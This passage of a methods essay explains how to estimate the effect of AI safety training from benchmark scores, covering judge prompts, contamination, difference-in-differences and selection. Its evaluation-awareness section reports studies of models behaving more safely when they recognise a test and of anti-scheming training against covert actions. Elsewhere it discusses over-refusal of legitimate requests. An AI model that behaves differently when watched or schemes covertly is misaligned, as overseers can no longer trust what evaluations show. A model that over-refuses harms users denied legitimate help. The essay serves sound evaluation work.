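If two items both have a difficulty of 1, a model with θ = 1 has a 50% chance of responding safely to either. For an item with a discrimination of 2, the chance is 12% at θ = 0 and 88% at θ = 2. For an item with a discrimination of 0.5, the chance only rises from 38% to 62% over the same range, so the response reveals much less about the model.

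The word "ability" is misleading here. A model can have a high θ on refusal items because it recognizes disguised requests or because its developer trained it to refuse nearly everything. The equation is the same in both cases, so fitting it doesn't separate capability from safety training.

Item response theory does help when many models score near the top of a benchmark. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter curve to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This benchmark has 1,000 items, so a score of 95.7% means 43 unsafe responses and 99.9% means one. That difference is real, but the highest estimates rest on very few failures, so small gaps between them are not very reliable.

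Item response theory can also help show whether different safety benchmarks measure the same thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues published results for 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They estimated each model's ability separately on every benchmark. For the 134 models with complete scores, they then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying traits that could explain the correlations between benchmarks.

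One factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted badly. Two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues settled on three and named them as follows:

- *Refusal strictness* covers three benchmarks of harmful requests and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.
- *Truthfulness* covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
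- *Contextual harm* covers AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and a benchmark of health questions. It has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

An average over these benchmarks can rise only because a model has become more reluctant to answer. Suppose new training raises the three refusal scores by 10 points each and lowers OR-Bench-Hard by 20. The average of the four rises by 2.5 points, and a reader who sees only that average won't know that the model now refuses many more legitimate requests. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal scores in their data.

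The factors also cast doubt on using a single capability adjustment. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that truthfulness rises with capability while resistance to jailbreaks does not. If that still holds, one slope for an averaged safety score would be too low for truthfulness and too high for refusal. Estimating separate slopes for refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness is better.

The number and meaning of the factors are less certain. A different version of the test for choosing the number of factors gave two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't clearly choose between two and three. The groups also match how the benchmarks are graded: language models grade all four benchmarks in the refusal group, both contextual-harm benchmarks use simple text matching, and both truthfulness benchmarks use other automatic scoring models. Desai and colleagues found that a shared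 scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. The three factors may therefore partly reflect differences in grading rather than different kinds of safety, which would also explain why Do-Not-Answer was grouped with TruthfulQA. The opposition between refusing and over-refusing is better supported, since it appears among benchmarks with the same kind of grader.

### Does the relation change sign as models grow?

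A single correlation or slope is misleading if the safety score rises with capability in some models and falls in others. Amin (2026) claims in the May preprint *Lying Is Just a Phase* that better reasoning goes with lower truthfulness in small base models and higher truthfulness in large ones.

Amin measures reasoning with HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA. For each pair of neighbouring sizes in a model family, he divides the change in TruthfulQA score by the change in HellaSwag score. A negative ratio means the larger model gained on reasoning but lost on truthfulness. Across 63 base models from 16 families, he reports that the ratio usually turns positive above a critical size, which ranges from 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) for the OPT family to 7 billion for Falcon.

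The basic idea is plausible. Researchers had already found tasks on which performance falls and then recovers as models grow, and Amin presents his work as an explanation of that pattern. As models grow, they may get better at reproducing popular myths before they get better at identifying them as false.

Amin's most striking number, a correlation of −0.989 between reasoning and truthfulness in the Pythia family, is weaker support than it looks. It is based on only eight models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Amin puts Pythia's critical size at about 3.5 billion, so the two largest models should already show the relation reversing, but a correlation that close to −1 across all eight is almost incompatible with a reversal. The 95% interval for the critical size runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, so it could be above the size of the largest Pythia model. The strong positive correlations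 come from large models in other families, such as Llama and Falcon, which differ from Pythia in more than size.

In the Qwen3 and Phi families, truthfulness rises with reasoning at every size tested, so the sign never changes. Amin attributes this to carefully selected training data, which he says moved the critical size below the smallest model. That may be right, but if the critical size can always lie below the available models, his claim becomes very hard to refute. Amin says that a family of at least five models covering 0.1 to 10 billion parameters without a sign change would weaken his case. Qwen3, with five models, comes close to meeting that condition.

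Amin also cites the OLMo family as independent confirmation, but he used OLMo's scores to calibrate the boundary they are supposed to confirm. OLMo's HellaSwag score rises by 13.9 points between 1 and 7 billion parameters, while its TruthfulQA score stays at 31.1%. That gives a ratio of zero, which is consistent with a turning point, but two models can't show that the ratio was negative before it or positive afterwards.

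Across 34 of the strongest recent models, from 10 laboratories, he reports a correlation of +0.72 between scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Neither test measures truthfulness, so the result is not evidence about whether truthfulness rises with capability in these models.

A reversal within some older model families is therefore believable, but no one has established a general law with a known threshold. Even a reversal limited to some families is a good reason not to estimate a capability slope on small models and apply it to a large one. If the slope changes between them, the estimate could have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. The models used to estimate A's slope should be close in capability to A's two generations.

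## Keeping the measurement the same before and after

Developer A's scores of 60% and 78% are comparable only if evaluators ran the same test in the same way on both models. Published scores often don't meet that condition, because the older score usually dates from the older model's release, and the evaluators may since have replaced some items, rewritten a prompt or changed the grader.

Running the old model again on the later version of the test shows how much this matters. Write S(old, later) for the old model's score on the later version, and so on. The published change then splits into two parts:

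S(new, later) − S(old, earlier) = [S(new, later) − S(old, later)] + [S(old, later) − S(old, earlier)]

The second bracket compares a model with itself, so any difference in it comes from the test or from chance. If A's old model scored 66% on the later version, the test would account for 6 of the 18 points. If it scored 60% again, the test would account for none of them.

A rerun should use the same items, instructions, scorer and settings, including the limit on response length and the temperature, which controls how random the responses are. The provider used to access the model can also affect the score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, accessed Gemini 3 Pro through three providers and counted multiple-choice responses with no readable answer as wrong. These made up 3.0% of responses through one provider and 0.6% through each of the others. Gringras also discarded 2,000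 responses because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than Gemini 3 Pro. Evaluators should therefore record which model version produced each response.

When the old model can't be rerun because its developer has withdrawn or updated it, the next best option is to rescore its saved responses with the new grader. This removes any difference in grading, but not any difference in prompts or settings.

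### Judges and their instructions

The verdicts of a language model used as a grader, often called a judge, depend on how the evaluator words its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the same responses under 12 prompts. All 12 defined harm in the same way. Half asked the judge to check a response claim by claim, and half asked for one overall verdict. Half also cast the judge as a safety expert, while the rest described the task neutrally. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

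The same DeepSeek V3 responses had a harmful-response rate of 13.3% under one judge prompt and 37.5% under another. As safety scores, these are 86.7% and 62.5%, a gap larger than A's whole gain. The two prompts differ in structure and framing as well as wording, but rewording alone still moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. The strictest wording called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" where a milder one had "senior AI safety evaluator", and it is hard to tell from reading them which is stricter.

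Most of the disagreement concerned copyright, where it is often debatable whether a response is harmful. Across the six models together, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts for copyright requests, but by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. The choice of prompt therefore matters less to an analyst who is only interested in weapons. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the study does not show which prompt is right.

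The check is easy to run because it needs no new responses. A can grade both models' saved responses with one fixed version of the judge and one prompt, repeat the grading with several other wordings of the prompt, and report the range of differences between the models' scores. If the gain is 18 points under one wording and 5 under another, A shouldn't publish only the 18-point figure.

Using the same judge for both models is not always enough, since the judge may make different mistakes about each. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) further trained four small open models on harmless material, such as school mathematics and science questions, then tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmarks. The judge model, Llama Guard, rated 27% of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses as harmful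 before training on multiple-choice science questions and 49% after. But models trained this way had often learned to answer everything with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless letters as unsafe, so models that had lost the ability to hold a conversation appeared to have become less safe.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also show that the choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion. After training on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmful rate well below its original rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. In a smaller Llama model trained on general instructions, the harmful rate fell during training while the share of requests it complied with rose. This can happen because a model can give a harmless response to a dangerous request, which a judge of harm counts as safe and a judge of refusal counts as a failure.

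People should therefore label a random sample of responses from both of A's models, without knowing which model wrote which. If the judge's labels differ from theirs more often for one model than the other, part of the gain may be a grading error. Nonsense responses need their own category. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest tracking perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a reference language model, since very high values often indicate incoherent text.

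### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Changing the format of a question can change the score as much as changing the judge. Gringras gave five models the same 220 items, once as multiple-choice questions and once as open questions.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
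| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The models looked safer but less knowledgeable on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. These differences come partly from scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones. Gringras therefore treats them as differences between two complete test procedures and does not claim that the models behave more safely in one format.

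Models also differ widely around these averages. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% on multiple choice and 75.0% on open questions, a gain of 32.9 points. GPT-5.2 gained only 2.9 points, from 57.1% to 60.0%, so the ranking of the two models reversed. A developer who switched from multiple choice to open questions between generations could report a large gain or almost none, depending on the model.

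Sometimes the format changes without the evaluator noticing. Gringras's main experiment scored 60,112 responses from six models, comparing their direct answers with their answers inside three kinds of *scaffold*. A scaffold is software that organises a model's work into several steps. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than a percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model work on each separately and combines the results.

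Much of this apparent loss of safety probably came from breaking the test. Most of the benchmarks were multiple choice, and the separate parts almost never included the answer options. When Gringras put the options back on 200 items, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but a fifth, Llama 4, recovered none. Anyone comparing old scores from a bare model with new scores from an agent could still run into the same problem. An independent replication would be valuable because Gringras built most of the study's software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. The drop for map-reduce did remain when Gringras left Opus out.

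To check for a format effect, A can run both generations in both formats, with the same kind of judge where possible. A gain that appears in only one format may still be real, but A should report it as a gain on that format.

### Preparation for the test

A new model can also do better because its training resembled the test more closely. Developers now include question-and-answer material in pretraining and choose their data partly based on benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves. A model can be trained on multiple-choice questions without having seen the ones on the benchmark.

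They tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fitted the curve

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise, α is how steeply they rise after that, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much higher newer models score than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

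Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards θ was only 0.5 points on each benchmark. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones comparatively little, as one would expect if the newer models had already had most of this practice.

Two further experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make it less likely that so much practice simply hid a difference that had some other cause. In the first, they gave the practice only to copies of the older models. The copies gained an advantage of 8.6 and 22.3 points, similar to the one the newer models had. In the second, they changed the format of MMLU. Instead of listing the options, they took whichever answer the model rated most likely as a continuation of the question. The newer models'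 advantage fell to 0.8 points with no extra training. Apparently the newer models were better at multiple choice but didn't know much more for their size.

The adjusted scores estimate how these models would compare if they had all been prepared equally well. That comparison is useful to someone who plans to train a model further before using it, but it is the wrong one for someone who will use the model as released, with whatever preparation the developer gave it.

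A comparison of safety scores should equalize only preparation outside the treatment. Refusal practice is the treatment, so if A gave its old model the same refusal practice as the new one and the gap closed, this would show that the practice works, not that the gain was spurious. A could give both models practice in the benchmark's answer format using harmless questions, but this needs care because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that training on harmless material can move safety scores in either direction. Outsiders can instead copy the second experiment and put the same requests in a format that A had no reason to practise.

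### Exposure to the benchmark itself

Leaked test items are a separate problem. Researchers often look for traces of a benchmark in the training data, but those traces don't show how much the leak changed the score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the change by leaking answers on purpose.

Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The correct one depended on a made-up fact that no model could work out from the task. Singh then trained two *adapters*, small sets of added weights, for each model and programming language. Adapter A learned the facts for one half of the tasks and adapter B for the other half. Every task therefore has a score from an adapter that had seen the answer and a score from one that had not:

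effect of exposure = average over tasks of (accuracy of the exposed adapter − accuracy of the unexposed adapter)

This crossed design neatly solves the usual problem that leaked items may simply be easier, because each task is compared with itself. Both adapters also had the same amount of training.

| Model | Tasks | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
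| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

The models did no better than guessing without exposure and improved with it, though less than one might expect when the training data repeated every fact dozens of times. The effect was almost unchanged when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and between 2.80 and 5.60 points remained after Singh rebuilt them with a different structure. So rewording old items does little to protect against leaks.

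These figures can't be used to correct A, because Singh's tasks were impossible without the leaked fact, whereas a model can refuse a dangerous request it hasn't seen before. Singh also trained each adapter only once, so the intervals don't account for differences between training runs. The finding that the effect depends on both the model and the material still applies.

The best check is a set of new, unpublished items written to the same specification as the old ones. Evaluators should run both model generations on them, because the new items may be harder. If the gain is 18 points on the public items and 10 on the new ones, exposure to the public items is an obvious possible explanation for the other 8, but a difference in difficulty can also make a gain larger or smaller.

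### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Let q be the share of test cases in which the model recognises the test. Its overall rate of bad behaviour is then

rate = q × (rate when aware) + (1 − q) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it recognises that it is being tested and in 10% when it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of a benchmark's cases as tests, the benchmark shows a misbehaviour rate of 8.4%. If a later version recognises 60% of them and is otherwise the same, the rate falls to 5.2%, even though the model still misbehaves in 10% of cases where it doesn't suspect a test.

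In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to scheme, which means pursuing a hidden aim while pretending to cooperate. They measured covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. According to the later paper *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Schoen and colleagues ran counterfactual tests, which ask what the same model would have done if its reasoning about being evaluated had been different. Such reasoning made covert actions less common. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from the models recognising the tests.

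Comparing cases in which a model mentions a test with cases in which it doesn't would be weaker evidence than intervening on its reasoning, because the cases that prompt such remarks may be the more obvious tests. Capability training can also raise models' awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 finding that models mentioned tests much more often after reinforcement learning aimed purely at capability.

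Later studies produced conflicting results on how much awareness matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes two from 2026. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, on the FORTRESS benchmark. The effect may well depend on the model and the benchmark.

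Counting a model's remarks about being tested is also an unreliable way to measure awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it, and a model can recognise a test and act on it without mentioning it. In one experiment described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

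In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added sentence about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. These two results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that benchmark scores overstate how safely models behave in use, because the models were at least as cautious when told that the situation was real. They may simply respond to any hint that the request is serious.

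In the same experiment, the measured drops also depended on the scorer. When Nayan and colleagues looked for refusals by keyword instead of using a judge model, both drops shrank to less than a point.

Developers have begun to check whether their own models are aware of being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 showed some signs of this awareness and of reasoning about how its work would be graded, with "only modest behavioral effects". For an earlier model, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with awareness. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that this modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other evaluations. Anthropic also suggests that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would ask the same question with real users.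 thezvi reasonably replies that this shouldn't be hard to test.

Developer A can apply that kind of suppression to both of its generations and compare the scores. An outsider can rewrite the benchmark's requests to look like ordinary use and see whether the gain shrinks. If it doesn't, awareness of the obvious test cues probably didn't produce the gain. If it does, the rewriting may also have made the requests harder to recognise as dangerous, so people should first check that the new versions are as harmful as the originals.

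### What a comparison with other models removes

Subtracting the change in developer B's scores from the change in developer A's removes the effect of a measurement problem only if the problem moved both developers' scores by the same amount. We can use Zhang's data to check how often that happens. Suppose none of the models had changed, but an evaluator graded last year's responses with a claim-by-claim prompt and this year's with an overall-verdict prompt.

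| Model | Harmful rate, claim by claim | Harmful rate, overall verdict | Apparent change in safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3% | 29.0% | −13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8% | 16.8% | −11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.5% | −0.6 |
| MiniMax M2 | 2.6% | 0.5% | +2.1 |

How much of DeepSeek's false decline cancels depends on the comparison model. With Claude Sonnet, most of it cancels and 2.7 points remain, but 13.1 points remain with GPT-4.1, and the error grows to 15.8 points with MiniMax M2. Errors from a change of format cancel no more reliably, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 responded so differently to open questions. Anyone with the saved responses can fix a change of judge by grading them again, so there is little reason to rely on the error cancelling.

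The effect of general test preparation cancels better, to the extent that the whole industry prepares. If A and B both added similar question-and-answer material to their pretraining between generations, both scores rise and the subtraction removes most of the rise. It removes too little if A prepared more than B. The effect of exposure to the benchmark is less likely to cancel, because exposure depends on what each developer's data happened to contain. A's safety training widens the difference in exposure if its practice requests came from the same sources as the benchmark, since B's models never saw those requests.

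If reinforcement learning for capability makes A's and B's new models equally good at recognising tests, and the models change their behaviour equally in response, the effect on their scores cancels out of the estimate. The effect of any test awareness that comes from A's safety training stays in, because B's models did not have that training. This awareness is a mediator, so the points gained through it belong in the estimate. Whether users see any of that benefit depends on how A's model behaves when nothing suggests a test, which can't be learned from B's scores.

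## Choosing comparison models and calculating the difference in differences

Suppose evaluators have run the same test in the same way on two successive generations of a model from developer A and two from developer B. B's score rose from 55% to 65% without A's safety training.

| Developer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (treated) | 60% | 78% | 18 points |
| B (comparison) | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
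| A's lead over B | 5 points | 13 points | 8 points |

If A would also have gained 10 points without the safety training, its new model would have scored 70%, and the training accounts for the rest:

(78 − 60) − (65 − 55) = 8 points

This is the difference in differences, the treated models' before-and-after change minus the comparison models' change over the same period. The bottom row of the table shows the same result as A's lead over B, which grew by 8 points, from 5 before to 13 afterwards. B's models don't have to be as safe as A's to serve as a comparison, because the subtraction removes any constant lead.

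*Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2018) traces the method to John Snow's 1855 study of cholera in London. One water company had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage and another had not, so Snow could compare how deaths changed among each company's customers. Economists now routinely use the method to study new laws and policies that weren't assigned at random.

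### Deriving the effect on the treated models

Write A₀ and A₁ for developer A's average scores before and after, and B₀ and B₁ for developer B's. As before, (a) marks a score with the safety training and (∅) a score without it. The calculation above is then

estimate = [A₁(a) − A₀(∅)] − [B₁(∅) − B₀(∅)]

The score that nobody observed, A₁(∅), does not appear. Adding it and subtracting it again leaves the total unchanged, but the terms can now be regrouped:

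estimate = [A₁(a) − A₁(∅)] + {[A₁(∅) − A₀(∅)] − [B₁(∅) − B₀(∅)]}

The part before the plus sign is the effect of the training on A's new model, which economists call the average effect on the treated. The part in braces is how much A would have changed without the training, minus how much B did change. The parallel trends assumption is that this part is zero, and if it isn't, the estimate is wrong by that amount.

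| A's new model without the training | Effect of the training | Difference in untreated trends | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 12 points | 6 − 10 = −4 | 8 points |
| 70% | 8 points | 10 − 10 = 0 | 8 points |
| 74% | 4 points | 14 − 10 = 4 | 8 points |

The four observed scores are the same in every row, so an analyst cannot tell from them which row is true and needs other evidence that the trends would have been parallel.

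Even if A's and B's gains would have been equal without the safety training, the 8-point estimate applies only to A's new model, because the same training might have a larger or smaller effect on B's.

Analysts usually get the same number from a regression:

score = α + β·Treated + γ·After + δ·(Treated × After) + error

Treated is 1 for A's models and 0 for B's, and After is 1 for the later generation and 0 for the earlier one. α = 55 is B's old score, β = 5 is A's initial lead, γ = 10 is B's change, and δ = 8 is the difference in differences. With four scores and four coefficients, the regression fits perfectly, so estimating the uncertainty requires more models or repeated runs.

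With several developers and generations, a common extension is

score_it = α_i + λ_t + δD_it + error_it

Here i is the developer and t is the generation. α_i is a fixed level for each developer, λ_t is a change shared by all developers, and D_it is 1 if developer i has introduced the training by generation t. Economists call this a two-way fixed effects regression. With two developers and two generations it gives the same 8 points, but it can give badly wrong estimates when developers introduce the training at different times.

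### What makes a comparison model suitable

B's change has to stand in for the change A would have had without the safety training, so the same outside developments should have affected both. If A's generations are released a year apart and B's only six months apart, B's change covers about half as much of the industry's progress. If benchmark scores rise with capability, the estimate will then usually be too high. The analyst may be able to fix this by using an older B model as the starting point.

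The models should also be of the same kind. Suppose A's new model is its first to reason at length before answering, while both of B's models answer immediately. The change in A's safety score then includes any effect of the reasoning, which subtracting B's change won't remove. Unless the reasoning was part of the safety training, a better comparison would be a developer that also switched to reasoning models between the same two generations.

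The starting scores can differ, but not by too much. A comparison model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, even if the developments that helped it would have raised the score of A's model by 10. Subtracting 5 points instead of 10 would wrongly attribute the other 5 to A's training.

Developer B can use safety training, as most commercial developers do, but it needs to have kept that training roughly the same for both model generations. The training's effect is then in both scores and mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

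The analyst should choose the comparison models before looking at their safety scores. Suppose three other developers look equally suitable and their scores rose by 4, 10 and 16 points. The estimated effect of A's training is then 14, 8 or 2 points, depending on which developer is used. Someone who picks a developer after seeing the scores can choose a large or small estimate. Averaging the three estimates gives 8 points, and the analyst should also report the range. *Beyond Parallel Trends* (2025) similarly recommends comparing each treated group with a set of close comparison groups and averaging their outcomes.

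The closest match may come from A itself. If A also released a smaller model in each generation and gave neither one the new safety training, the smaller models would share much of the flagship's pretraining data and test preparation. But developers often train small models on the answers of large ones. If A did this, its small model would pick up some of the effects of the safety training from the flagship's answers. In general, the more a comparison model has in common with the flagship, the more likely it is that the flagship's training also changed the comparison model.

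### Spillover, rival programmes and early effects

So far, only A's new score has contained any effect of new safety training. To see what happens if the others do too, write e(A₁) for the points that such training added to A's new score, e(A₀) for the points it added to A's old score, and so on for B. If the trends are otherwise parallel, then

estimate = [e(A₁) − e(A₀)] − [e(B₁) − e(B₀)]

The analyst wants to estimate e(A₁). Points added to B's new score or A's old score make the estimate too low, and points added to B's old score make it too high. Each row below calculates the effect from the estimate of 8 points.

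| What happened | Points added | Effect of A's training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0 | 8 |
| A's training spilled over to B's new model | e(B₁) = 3 | 11 |
| B introduced a safety programme of its own | e(B₁) = 4 | 12 |
| A's old model already had part of the training | e(A₀) = 2 | 10 |

Spillover is an effect of one model's safety training on other models' scores. The assumption that rules it out, which König and colleagues call *no interference*, is that treating one unit does not affect the outcomes of another. This assumption can fail between AI developers in several ways. Developer B may copy a method that developer A has published. Both may buy practice data from the same supplier. B may also train on answers written by A's models, perhaps unintentionally, because text collected from the web can include other companies' chatbot conversations.

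Spillover usually makes the training look less effective than it was, but the opposite is possible. Suppose B collects answers from A's model, filters out the refusals because they seem unhelpful, and trains on the rest. B's new model might then become less cautious, which would make e(B₁) negative and the estimate too high.

The simplest protection against spillover is to use comparison models that finished training before A's method, data or new model became available. A model that B releases in the same month as A's is fairly safe, since B will have done most of the training earlier, but one released a year later is much riskier. The comparison therefore gets worse over time if an analyst follows the effect over several generations of models. If the question is how much A's research has helped the whole industry, the spillover is part of the answer, so subtracting it would be a mistake.

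A rival programme at B is probably the more common problem, because developers often revise their safety training from one generation to the next. If B's new programme added 4 points, the estimate of 8 is roughly how much more A's programme added than B's. That may be useful to A, but it is not the effect A set out to measure. Outsiders may have trouble telling which effect they have estimated, because developers seldom describe their safety training in enough detail. They should at least read what B has published about both models and drop B from the comparison if it announced a major new safety effort between the two.

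The estimate can also be wrong when B's safety programme stays the same, because the same training can have a smaller effect on a stronger base model. In the earlier example, it had an effect of 8 points on the weak base model and 4 on the strong one. If the effect of B's programme fell by the same amount between its two generations, e(B₁) − e(B₀) would be −4, and the true effect of A's new training would be 4 points instead of 8. The error disappears if the effect of A's existing safety training also fell by 4 points.

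The last row of the table covers effects that begin before the recorded date. Economists call the requirement that e(A₀) is zero *no anticipation*, because people may change their behaviour once they hear that a law is coming. Models don't anticipate their training, but its recorded start date can be wrong. A may announce a safety programme with its new model after trying out half of it in the last update to the old one. The evaluator may also have tested a later version of the old model than the one A first released, a problem that came up with OpenAI's Sol.

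Early effects can make the estimate too high if the old model received less safety work because the new programme was coming. For example, A may have postponed routine safety fixes until the next generation. Whether early effects push the estimate up or down, A can use an older version as the baseline, from before anyone began work on the programme. This lengthens the interval, giving the untreated trends of A and B more time to diverge.

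### Selective testing and release

A published score may be unusually high because the developer chose it from several. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test many variants of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard (now LMArena) and withdraw the scores they didn't want. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

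The votes on that leaderboard measure which answers people prefer, so the study doesn't show how much selection inflates safety scores. But anyone can run a public safety benchmark privately as often as they like, and no leaderboard records the attempts. Developers probably take advantage of this at least sometimes.

The size of the error depends on how much the variants' scores vary. Suppose A makes several equally safe variants of its new model, and their measured scores vary by chance around the true value, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 10 will score about 3 points too high, and the best of 27 about 4 points too high. If A published the best of 10 for its new model, and everyone else tested each model once, about 3 of the estimated 8 points would be due to luck.

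If A had also published the best of 10 for its old model, the effect of luck would cancel out, provided the scores varied equally in both generations. If B selected its new score in this way and A did not, the estimate would be too low. Selection biases the estimate when the amount of it changed differently at the two developers, and outsiders rarely know whether it did.

Testing the released models again removes this kind of luck, because a lucky score is unlikely to repeat. Using new items also helps, in case the winning variant happened to suit the old ones. A second test won't remove real differences between variants. If a different random seed made one variant safer, its users benefit, but the gain came from choosing that variant rather than from the safety training. To separate the two effects, A would have to report how many variants it made and their average score.

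*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that owners of closed models get more of the leaderboard's data than developers of open ones. It estimated that even limited extra data could improve results on ArenaHard, a test set from the same source, by up to 112% in relative terms. If A gained similar access to a safety benchmark between its two generations and B didn't, subtracting B's score change from A's would leave that benefit in the estimated effect of the safety training.

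Selection also affects which models exist for an analyst to study in the first place. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines a case where this may have produced a very large error. Researchers have tried to measure how fast training methods are improving by comparing published models of different dates and sizes. Their result depends on a ratio:

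rate of algorithmic progress = β_year / β

β_year is the improvement in performance per year when the amount of training data stays the same, and β is the improvement from a given proportional increase in data. The trouble is that companies decide how much data to use, and the quality of their algorithms may influence that decision. The comparison then mixes the benefit of more data with differences in algorithms that the analyst can't see. Experiments that vary only the data avoid this problem.

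The published models give a β of around 0.04, which Whitfill suspects is too low. If so, dividing by it makes progress look too fast, by a factor of roughly nine on a first estimate. The direction of the error was not obvious beforehand, since Whitfill also mentions a reason to expect the companies with the most data to have the best algorithms, which would normally make β too high.

Safety training has the same weakness, because developers decide how much of it to do. If A adds safety training whenever a draft of the new model scores badly, the treated models are the ones that would have scored worst without it. Their untreated trend would lie below B's, so difference in differences would underestimate the effect. Selection can therefore bias the result in either direction, even when every published score is accurate.

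### When developers adopt the training at different dates

With more than two developers, some will usually introduce a kind of safety training before others. Economists often face the same problem. Goodman-Bacon counted 93 difference-in-differences papers in five journals from 2014 and 2015, and half had treatments that began at different dates. Most such studies used the two-way fixed effects regression, which can give misleading answers when start dates differ.

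The table shows three more hypothetical developers. Without the training, each would gain 5 points per generation. The training adds 4 points in the generation that introduces it and 10 points in the next, because by then the developer has had time to improve it.

| Developer | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (adopts in generation 2) | 50% | 59% | 70% |
| D (adopts in generation 3) | 50% | 55% | 64% |
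| E (never adopts) | 50% | 55% | 60% |

Comparing C with D between generations 1 and 2 works well, because D has not adopted the training yet:

(59 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 4 points

Between generations 2 and 3, D adopts the training while C already has it. Using C as the comparison gives

(64 − 55) − (70 − 59) = −2 points

The training raised D's score by 4 points, but this calculation gives an estimated effect of −2 points. The error arises because C's own training became more effective, which accounts for 6 of the 11 points C gained, and the calculation subtracts those 6 points from D's result. The trends without training are exactly parallel, so they don't contribute to the error.

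Goodman-Bacon proved that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of all the comparisons of this kind in the data, including the bad ones. With only C and D, the two comparisons get equal weight and the regression estimates an effect of 1 point. That is lower than any of the training's actual effects, which were 4 and 10 points for C and 4 points for D. Adding developer E raises the estimate to 4 points, still below the average effect of 6.

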